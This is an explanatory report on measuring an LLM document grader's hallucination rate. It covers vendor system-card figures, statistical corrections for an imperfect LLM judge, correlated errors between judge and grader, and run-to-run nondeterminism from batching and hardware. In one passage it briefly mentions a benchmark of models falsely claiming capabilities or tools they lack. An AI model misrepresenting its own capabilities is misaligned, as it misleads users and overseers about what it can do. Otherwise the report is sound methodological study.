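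The measured rate can also rise because the staff become stricter as they gain experience, even if the model's answers are as good as before. When one of Pinterest's alerts goes off, the team relabels the same items, and experts review those with the most influence on the estimate, before anyone accepts the change as real. The agency could do something similar by mixing a few dozen old answers into each month's sample and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

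### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT conversations

The best-known attempt to measure hallucinations under realistic conditions is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document released with the model. OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them search the web. This only approximates production sampling, because the new models wrote fresh answers for the test.

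A language model with web access did most of the checking. It extracted factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. People then independently judged claims it had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims is high compared with the measured error rates, which are between 4% and 13%.

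OpenAI published these results:

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer with a 4.5% error rate, or about one wrong claim in every three answers. Only about one answer in 21 had a major error, so either most of the errors were minor or several fell in the same answer. The card's hallucination section doesn't state how many conversations OpenAI used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for these figures.

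Later figures suggest that the measured hallucination rate depends as much on the method as on the model. According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 reported hallucinations in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 7.3% of its answers, compared with 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's claim rate is a quarter of the earlier figure, but its answer rate is about 50% higher. An improved model would be unlikely to lower one rate and raise the other, so OpenAI probably changed how it extracted or judged claims. Comparing models within one card is therefore much safer than comparing figures from different cards.

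For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI switched to a test that can't be used to estimate the hallucination rate in production. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. It measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to hallucination, and it warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in production. The same test is the only one listed under hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

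OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but an agency could not use them in place of the missing rate to predict invented quotations. The benchmark probably measures a model's false claims about its own capabilities, such as claiming to have a tool it doesn't have. OpenAI placed it among its alignment tests, and the ratio of the two scores matches the post's statement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities.

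The 4.2% was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the figure had dropped to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the setup and the run. That noise is as large as the figure itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. The Wilson interval for 4.2% would be 2.8% to 6.3% with 500 items and 3.7% to 4.8% with 5,000.

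### Why a chatbot's rate does not carry over to a document grader

OpenAI's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests how well a rate from one set of conversations predicts the rate in another. The first set was WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these at random and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They then used a language model to look for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, from harassment to fabricated facts, and compared the rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 private ChatGPT conversations per model.

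The samples were large enough to detect very rare behaviour. By the rule of three, a behaviour with a true rate of 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. Even so, the predictions were rough, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 of the production rate in either direction (1.04 orders of magnitude). Sheahan and Carroll reasonably consider this a success, because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude and the public conversations were two to three years old. An outside auditor could use such predictions to tell common failures from rare ones. But if the public data gave a rate of 0.1%, the production rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%.

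The researchers associate six of the behaviours with agents, meaning models that use tools and work through several steps. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Fabricating facts is one of the six, but the researchers don't report its error separately.

In this comparison, both sets of conversations came from people chatting with an assistant, and the models and list of behaviours were the same. A document grader differs from a chatbot in more ways than these two sets differed from each other. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two messages from the user, while the agency sends its grader a rubric and a 20,000-word report. ChatGPT's answers in the GPT-5 test contained six to nine factual claims on average, while the agency's grader returns a label, a short reason and one quotation.

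The definition of an error also changes. OpenAI's checker compared claims with what it could find on the web, whereas the agency compares them with the report. The two methods can therefore give different results when the model repeats a falsehood from the report or adds a true fact that isn't in it.

The agency's rate might be lower than ChatGPT's, because the model is given the relevant text and has only three fields to fill in. It might also be higher, because of bad scans or because the rubric requires a quotation even when the report contains no suitable sentence. If the agency started from a published rate of 2% and the factor of 11 applied to its case, its true rate could be from 0.2% to 22%. Finding six errors in 300 of its own answers would narrow that range to between 0.9% and 4.3%.

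## Using a second model to check the first

At 300 answers every three months, one person would need more than eight years to check all 10,000 of the agency's answers against their reports. A judge model could do it much sooner. It takes a report and the grader's answer, and outputs whether the report supports the answer. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's labelling model works about 15 times faster than a human-only process, at less than a tenth of the cost.

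Suppose the judge flags 300 of the 10,000 answers as containing a hallucination. The flag rate is 3%, but the hallucination rate may differ because the judge will have missed some hallucinations and flagged some answers that contain none.

### From flag rate to hallucination rate

Every flag is either a real hallucination or a false alarm about a clean answer. If *h* is the true share of answers with a hallucination, then

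flag rate = *h* × sensitivity + (1 − *h*) × (1 − specificity)

This has the same form as the formula for how many reports describe consultation, except that the errors now come from the judge instead of the reports' authors. Solving for *h* gives

*h* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the agency's judge has a sensitivity of 50%. The same 300 flags then have very different meanings depending on its specificity:

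| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Implied hallucination rate | 4.1% | 0% |
| Answers with a hallucination | 408 | 0 |
| Flags on real hallucinations | 204 | 0 |
| False alarms | 96 | 300 |

At a specificity of 96%, the formula gives −2.2%, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Sensitivity has a smaller effect. If specificity is 99%, raising sensitivity from 50% to 80% lowers the estimate from 4.1% to 2.5%.

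Specificity has so much influence because most answers are clean. In the first column, each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate adds about 96 flags, while each extra point of sensitivity adds about four. The imbalance grows as errors become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. It applies the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and the agency's false alarm rate is a third of its measured rate.

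It takes many human checks to measure specificity well enough. If staff check 100 clean answers and find that the judge flagged one, the Wilson interval for specificity runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. The hallucination rate could then be from zero to 5.7%, even if the agency knew the sensitivity exactly. If the judge flagged ten of 1,000 clean answers instead, the range for the hallucination rate would narrow to 2.4% to 5.0%.

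### Adding the uncertainty about the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first posted in November 2025, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

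Here *p* is the flag rate among *n* answers, *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, and people have checked *m*₀ clean answers and *m*₁ hallucinated ones. The denominator contains Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. The agency's judge has a *J* of 0.49, so the correction roughly doubles the standard error.

Suppose the agency uses its random sample of 300 answers to measure the judge's accuracy. Staff found six hallucinations in the sample. The judge flagged three of them, along with three of the 294 clean answers. The corrected hallucination rate for the whole corpus is 4.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 7.9% after the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend. This estimate is less precise than the one from the 300 human checks alone, which had an interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, even though the judge graded every answer in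 the corpus.

Running the judge on more answers would barely help, because the flag rate contributes only about 4% of the variance. Most of the variance comes from having so few human checks, especially of hallucinated answers. Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of checks between clean and hallucinated answers, and in this example the best ratio is between four and five clean answers for each hallucinated one. But staff can't identify hallucinated answers before reading them, and the random sample has 49 clean answers for each hallucinated one.

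Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels. Their intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives canceled out.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to do this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

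Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, get more out of the human labels by using them differently. In the agency's sample, three of the six flagged answers contained a hallucination, as did three of the 294 unflagged ones. Applying those shares to the corpus gives

300 × 3/6 + 9,700 × 3/294 = 150 + 99 = 249

or 2.5%. This is the simplest form of their efficient estimator, and the agency used the same arithmetic for its site visits. Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), subtracts the judge's average error in the sample from its flag rate. The judge flagged six answers there and staff found six hallucinations, so the average error is zero and the estimate stays at 3.0%. The same data can therefore give 2.0% from the human checks alone, or 2.5%, 3.0% or 4.0% with the judge. An agency should choose its method before it sees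 the results.

The simulations by Chen and colleagues used 2,000 items, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator or from PPI++, a tuned version of PPI. In tests on real votes between pairs of chatbots, the better methods gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. However, the judges may have contributed nothing to this precision, because each test used 41 to 49 human votes, which by the textbook formula would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide without any judge.

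The efficient methods also need human labels from a random sample of the same corpus. Rogan–Gladen can use labels from a collection where hallucinations are more or less common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Before reusing last year's labels, the agency would have to check that both rates are the same on this year's reports.

### A judge that flagged nothing

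In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. A language model scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation had failed. The researchers compared the gate's decisions with a full human review of software-generated test conversations.

In one batch, the second model caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found (22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, although people confirmed 23 defects. Across several batches combined, it caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

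If the gate flags nothing, a statistical correction cannot recover the true defect rate. With a sensitivity of 22% and perfect specificity, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero defects. If the agency instead used the gate's actual performance in that batch, a sensitivity of zero and no false alarms, the formula would give 0/0, which is undefined. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations, Zhang and colleagues estimate a true rate of 29% to 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because they did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity is a share of recurring problems while the flag rate is a share of conversations.

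The judge model had detected many of the defects. In a later analysis of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the scoring rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge marked down 113 of the 114 conversations for "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate, because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

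This failure came mostly from the software around the model in a single product, so it doesn't show that judge models usually miss four problems in five. The test conversations also contained more hard cases than real traffic would. But an institution relies on the whole checking system, and a better model wouldn't have changed the zero. The agency could test its own system by inserting a few invented quotations into old answers and seeing whether the system flags them.

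### Corrected rates below zero

The opposite problem appears in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026). Four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses. A judge model decided whether each item existed in the relevant catalogue, and those that didn't counted as hallucinations. Ravikumar checked 201 recommendations by hand and used the results to correct the judge's hallucination rates separately for each catalogue.

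For films, three of the four corrected rates were negative, and the published figures suggest that one mistake by the judge was the cause. Of the 43 labelled films, 40 were in the catalogue. The judge's only error was to reject one of those 40, which gave it a false alarm rate of 2.5%. It had flagged 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% of the four models' recommendations, so the first three rates fell below zero when the correction subtracted 2.5 points. Without that mistake, none of them would have been negative. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to having only three labelled titles that were missing from the film catalogue.

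Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result and gave a separate estimate for films based on the human labels, 1.2% with an interval from 0.6% to 7.2%. Other researchers replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a model that looks for similar pairs of review comments. The model wrongly flagged three of 94 dissimilar pairs, an estimated false alarm rate of 3.2%, so the corrected rate is set to zero when the model flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. A zero produced this way means only that the flag rate was no higher than the estimated false alarm rate.

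A correction can stay positive and still be too uncertain to use. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often language models agree with authoritarian statements, and counted a response only when all three judge models agreed. The corrected rate for one model was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

### Errors that the judge and the grader share

If the grader misreads a sentence, a second model checking its work may misread it the same way and approve the answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this tendency on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark another's, the marks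 overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same provider.

Choosing a judge from another provider is reasonable, but it may not help much. After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a provider raised agreement on wrong answers by only two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across providers.

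Adding more judges has a similar limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. By the same calculation as for several fields in one report, the ten judges carried about as much independent evidence as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

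judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. They were still far more accurate, with a majority vote that was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small ones. Some of their shared errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels, since three good judges would all "fail" on a wrongly labelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they tested this on the weaker judges, which had many more errors of their own.

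These studies concern exam questions and preferences between answers, so the exact correlations may not apply to a judge that compares an answer with a report. The agency can measure the effect by calculating the judge's sensitivity only on its own grader's hallucinations. A judge might catch 80% of the errors in a public test set but only 50% of the grader's, because the two models make similar mistakes. If the judge flags 3% of answers and has 99% specificity, using 80% instead of 50% would lower the estimated hallucination rate from 4.1% to 2.5%.

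People also miss errors. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. If the staff and the judge both miss the same subtle hallucinations, the judge's measured sensitivity will be too high.

### Documents that are harder to judge

Ravikumar's judge was wrong on 2.3% of the labelled films, 7.5% of the businesses and 21.8% of the toys, so an average error rate would not have been accurate for any of the three. Many of the toys differed only in size or model number.

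The agency could have the same problem with its 1,000 poor scans. Suppose the judge's specificity is 99% on good scans but only 90% on poor ones, where garbled text makes true statements look unsupported. Even if the grader never hallucinated, the judge would flag 90 answers about good scans and 100 about poor ones, or 1.9% of the corpus. If staff had measured the judge only on good scans, the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate would be 1.8%.

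A random sample of the whole corpus, checked by humans, avoids this bias in the total because it includes poor scans in the right proportion. To report a separate rate for poor scans, the agency needs humans to check enough of them to calibrate the judge on such scans. Otherwise one mistaken verdict could decide a result, as happened with the film catalogue, where a single error determined the sign of three results.

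### Finding errors and comparing prompts

A judge that is too inaccurate to estimate a rate can still be very useful for finding errors. If the judge has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, a reviewer would find about 204 hallucinations in the 300 answers it flags, compared with about 12 in 300 answers chosen at random. Reading the flagged answers and correcting the errors would take one person about three months and halve the agency's hallucination rate.

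This kind of triage works less well when the second reader is another model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two classifiers that score material against a rubric and report their confidence. Language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much. Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but even with the best possible cut-offs, it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A human reader is more likely to notice errors that both models missed.

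A more accurate judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 4% of answers contain hallucinations and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. If the judge grades a very large number of answers, using human labels to correct its results gives an estimate about as precise as one from seven times as many human labels alone. The agency would still need people to check a random sample of answers to establish that its judge is that accurate.

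Judges are especially attractive for comparing two prompts on the same reports. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both prompts, the false alarms largely cancel and

difference in flag rates = *J* × difference in hallucination rates

With a *J* of 0.49, a fall in the flag rate from 3% to 2% means the hallucination rate fell by about two percentage points. If the agency knew *J* exactly, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points with 10,000 answers per prompt, compared with 2.7 points with 300 human-checked answers per prompt.

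A comparison of two models can go badly wrong if the judge grades one model's answers more accurately than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's *J* was only 0.09 on its answers and 0.38 on the other model's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of human labels, the better model appeared 33 points worse, with an interval from 19 to 49. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the difference at about 15 points.

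On mathematics questions, the judge's *J* didn't differ clearly between the models, but the shared correction still produced a confident estimate of a 9-point difference when the true difference was 0.3 points. The agency should therefore have staff check a random sample of answers from each prompt. If the judge is much less accurate on one prompt's answers, the agency should rely on the human checks for the comparison.

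## Why the same request can give different answers

A model can give the same report different labels even when the prompt is identical. So if the agency tries two prompts on a report and gets two different labels, the prompts may not have caused the difference. This run-to-run variation has several causes, and users can switch off only some of them.

### Random choice among likely tokens

One cause is deliberate, because the software that runs a model normally draws each token at random according to its probability. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The temperature, *T*, changes each probability *p* before the draw:

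new probability = *p*^(1/*T*) / (sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all tokens)

The probability of "yes" rises from 70% to 84% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 99.98% at 0.1. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, so software always takes the most likely token instead, which engineers call greedy decoding.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50% at a temperature of 1. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 98% and 94%. The 8B model's average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%, so measuring accuracy alone would hardly have shown the drop in consistency.

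Users can also keep the random draws but make them repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting number that determines the software's sequence of random numbers. The same seed produces the same tokens if the probabilities are also the same, but the probabilities often differ between runs.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Claude Opus 4.7 is one of several commercial models that don't let users lower the temperature. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, requested temperature 0 on 14 deployments, each a commercial model accessed through a particular provider or cloud platform. Eight rejected the setting, four accepted it but ignored it, and only the two deployments of the older Claude Haiku 4.5 applied it.

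Google made this change in steps. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly recommended leaving the setting alone, and the *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the newer model ignores custom values. The likely reason is that these models write long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them on reasoning sampled at random, and a model that always takes the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. The timing of Anthropic's change fits this explanation. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 in the same release that made adaptive thinking its only reasoning mode.

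Google suggests controlling determinism with a JSON schema, or with the thinking level, which sets how much the model reasons. A schema fixes the form of an answer, but the answer can still vary between "yes" and "no". The thinking level doesn't look like a good way to control determinism either, because when Suzuki set reasoning to its minimum on eight deployments, labels became less stable on seven.

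### Sums that depend on their order

Greedy decoding can also give different answers, because the probabilities themselves can change slightly from run to run. A model calculates them by adding up long lists of numbers, and on a computer the total can depend on the order of addition. In the 64-bit arithmetic that most programming languages use,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

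The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because the computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. It stores 1.00012 as exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

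A computer that repeats a sum in the same order rounds it the same way and gets the same total every time, so rounding produces different totals only when something else changes the order.

### The effect of other people's requests

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips whose many cores work in parallel. The operations that a model uses to produce text almost never depend on which core finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that finishing order is mostly the wrong explanation for differing answers, though it is a common one because the order in which cores finish might determine the order of addition. The company's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

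The order changes because of server load. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole list, but when it is small, the software may split one list among several cores to keep them busy and then add their partial totals. Both methods are valid, but they round differently. The agency's request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities at 3 a.m. and at 10 a.m., even though no text passes from one user's request to another's.

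Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The load on a server can also change a model's final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load while a model solved 1,319 mathematics problems, and 33 of its answers (2.5%) changed.

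### How one token can change a label

A rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". Another run of the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have". The two answers then continued from different text.

Suppose the agency's model writes its reason before its label and has reached the words "In March, staff met residents and". If "asked" is the more probable next word by a hundredth of a percentage point, the reason continues with residents' views and the label is "yes". A rounding difference that puts "told" ahead would lead the model to describe an information session and choose the label "no". By the time the model reaches the label, either answer may have a probability close to 100%. An auditor who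 looked only at that probability would see opposite grades from the two runs, but not that the choice between "asked" and "told" was nearly a tie.

Long reasoning gives such near-ties more chances to occur. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing between runs, a one-token answer would change 0.1% of the time, while a 1,000-token answer would change in at least one place 63% of the time. Most of these changes are harmless, as with the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, because they alter the wording of the reasoning but not the label.

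### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy, called batch-invariant computation, is to add each list in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. One step that needs this is attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. Standard software splits the work into however many pieces will keep the GPU busy. The batch-invariant version uses pieces of a fixed length, so a list of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Rounding errors remain, but they are the same on every run. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

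The fixed method is often slower than the one the software would otherwise choose. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions, neither of which the researchers had fully optimised.

SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models on a server, adopted the technique within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM, another such program, now has a batch-invariant mode too. But these modes can slow down a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. This slowdown may be why operators mostly use the technique for debugging and verification.

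The modes also don't work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens when the server handles the same text in different ways. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in every comparison with vLLM's mode. On Gemma 3 4B, the modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test, including changes in batch size. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the chosen token, but an institution can't assume that a program's "deterministic" setting works for the model it uses. Qin and colleagues built their own engine and proved, under stated assumptions, that its scores don't depend on batching. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than standard software.

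Newer methods reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a repeatable size, so it can keep much of the faster standard code. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. In their tests, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM. But Detent's settings have to suit the expected traffic, and the wrong ones can be several times slower.

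### Suzuki's test on a single server

Suzuki tested batch invariance on a task much like the agency's. A model read public documents that makers of blood glucose meters had filed with the US Food and Drug Administration, and decided whether they met a requirement. It returned a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and supporting quotations. Suzuki used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and ran it with vLLM on one GPU.

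Suzuki ran 70 prompts five times each, with eight senders submitting requests at the same time. With batch invariance switched off, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, the cited passages on eight and the label on five. With it on, each prompt gave the same output all five times, and all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier test in which Suzuki sent one request at a time. Batch invariance lengthened the run by 18%, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes. This slowdown was much smaller than those Xin and colleagues measured, perhaps because Suzuki's server spent most of its time reading long prompts and little writing short answers.

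Because nothing else changed between the two runs, this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation on this server. A second open model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern on the 57 prompts it could fit. With batch invariance off, its outputs varied on 50 prompts and its labels on four, and neither varied with it on. The newer Qwen3.8-27B would not run in the batch-invariant mode, and its labels varied on 12 of 70 prompts without it.

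### From one model to a whole pipeline

Even a repeatable grading model can give different answers if the text it receives changes. Suzuki therefore built a pipeline in which every step was meant to be deterministic, from text extraction to the final quotation check. It processed 337 documents with 3,150 pages, 100 of which needed OCR. For each of 776 device-requirement pairs, it retrieved the six best-matching passages and asked Gemma 4 for an assessment. The software recorded a hash at every step, a short code that changes if one character of the data changes, so Suzuki could see at which step two runs diverged.

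Suzuki then repeated the process with changes that shouldn't affect the result, including starting from an empty database, reversing the order of the documents, killing the server partway through, processing 16 items at once, using another machine with the same GPU model, and running it on a later day. All 776 assessments were byte-identical every time. Of the 776 written reasons, 746 were different from one another, so the system was not simply giving every device the same answer. The 516 assessments from a smaller set of documents about infusion pumps were also identical across four runs.

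Suzuki works for GFLOPS, the company that built and sells the pipeline, and is the inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. The study also didn't measure whether the assessments were correct.

Suzuki also removed the safeguards from individual steps. When the OCR software ran without batch invariance and processed 16 documents at once, the extracted text changed in 13 of the 42 documents that needed OCR, and in none of the others. When the embedding software ran without batch invariance, the embeddings changed for nearly every document. Retrieval could vary even when the embeddings were identical, because many search programs save time by searching only part of the collection. After Suzuki loaded the same passages in reverse order, one such program, hnswlib, returned the same top six passages in the same order for only 5 of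 33 queries. A more thorough search setting fixed this, as did comparing each query with every passage, which is practical when the search covers a single document or device.

### Hardware and server settings

Batch invariance fixes the order of addition on one model of GPU, but another model may add in a different order. Suzuki ran the pipeline on an NVIDIA H100 instead of the original RTX PRO 6000, with the same software and settings, and 34 of the 776 labels changed (4.4%). A second H100 machine reproduced the first one's results exactly, so the difference between the two kinds of chip was consistent.

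| Change to the pipeline | Assessments with a different model output | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same GPU model and settings, repeated | 0 of 776 | 0 |
| H100 GPU | 659 | 34 |
| Smaller reading limit, one item at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller reading limit, eight at a time (two runs) | 114 and 122 | 6 and 8 |
| Smaller reading limit, sixteen at a time | 167 | 8 |

Of the 34 label changes, 30 occurred among the 650 assessments whose prompts were identical on both GPUs, so most came from the grading model's own arithmetic. OCR and retrieval also changed on the H100, which altered the prompts for 126 of the assessments. Nearly all the label changes were between "Satisfied" and "Cannot determine", and only one was between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied". The quotation check was involved in 11 of them. The pipeline downgrades a label to "Cannot determine" if it can't find any of the label's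 quotations in the source, so a slightly miscopied quotation can change the label even when the model's judgement stays the same.

The reading limit in the table is the maximum number of prompt tokens the server processes in one step, which Suzuki lowered from 16,600 to 4,096. When a small limit can't fit all the waiting prompts, the server divides them differently depending on which others are waiting, and vLLM's batch-invariant mode doesn't fully compensate for this. Two runs with the same small limit differed on 143 outputs. An agency that wants to reproduce its grades therefore has to record the GPU model and server settings along with the prompt and the language model's name.

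Higher precision is another way to reduce these differences. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that combined two GPU models, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero on that contest and usually well below one point on other tests. Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip but doesn't rule out flips, and it needs more computation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a stricter method called ReproFuse, which uses only standardised arithmetic operations to get identical results on different GPU models.

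### Provider changes under the same model name

An agency that uses a commercial service can't apply most of these remedies, because it doesn't control the provider's GPUs or server settings and usually can't see them. The provider can also change the model. On October 13, 2026, Suzuki requested Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's Gemini API and received answers from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google had announced five days earlier that it was retiring the older model and would redirect requests automatically. That day, Google's other developer platform was still using the older model for requests that named Gemini 3.5 Flash.

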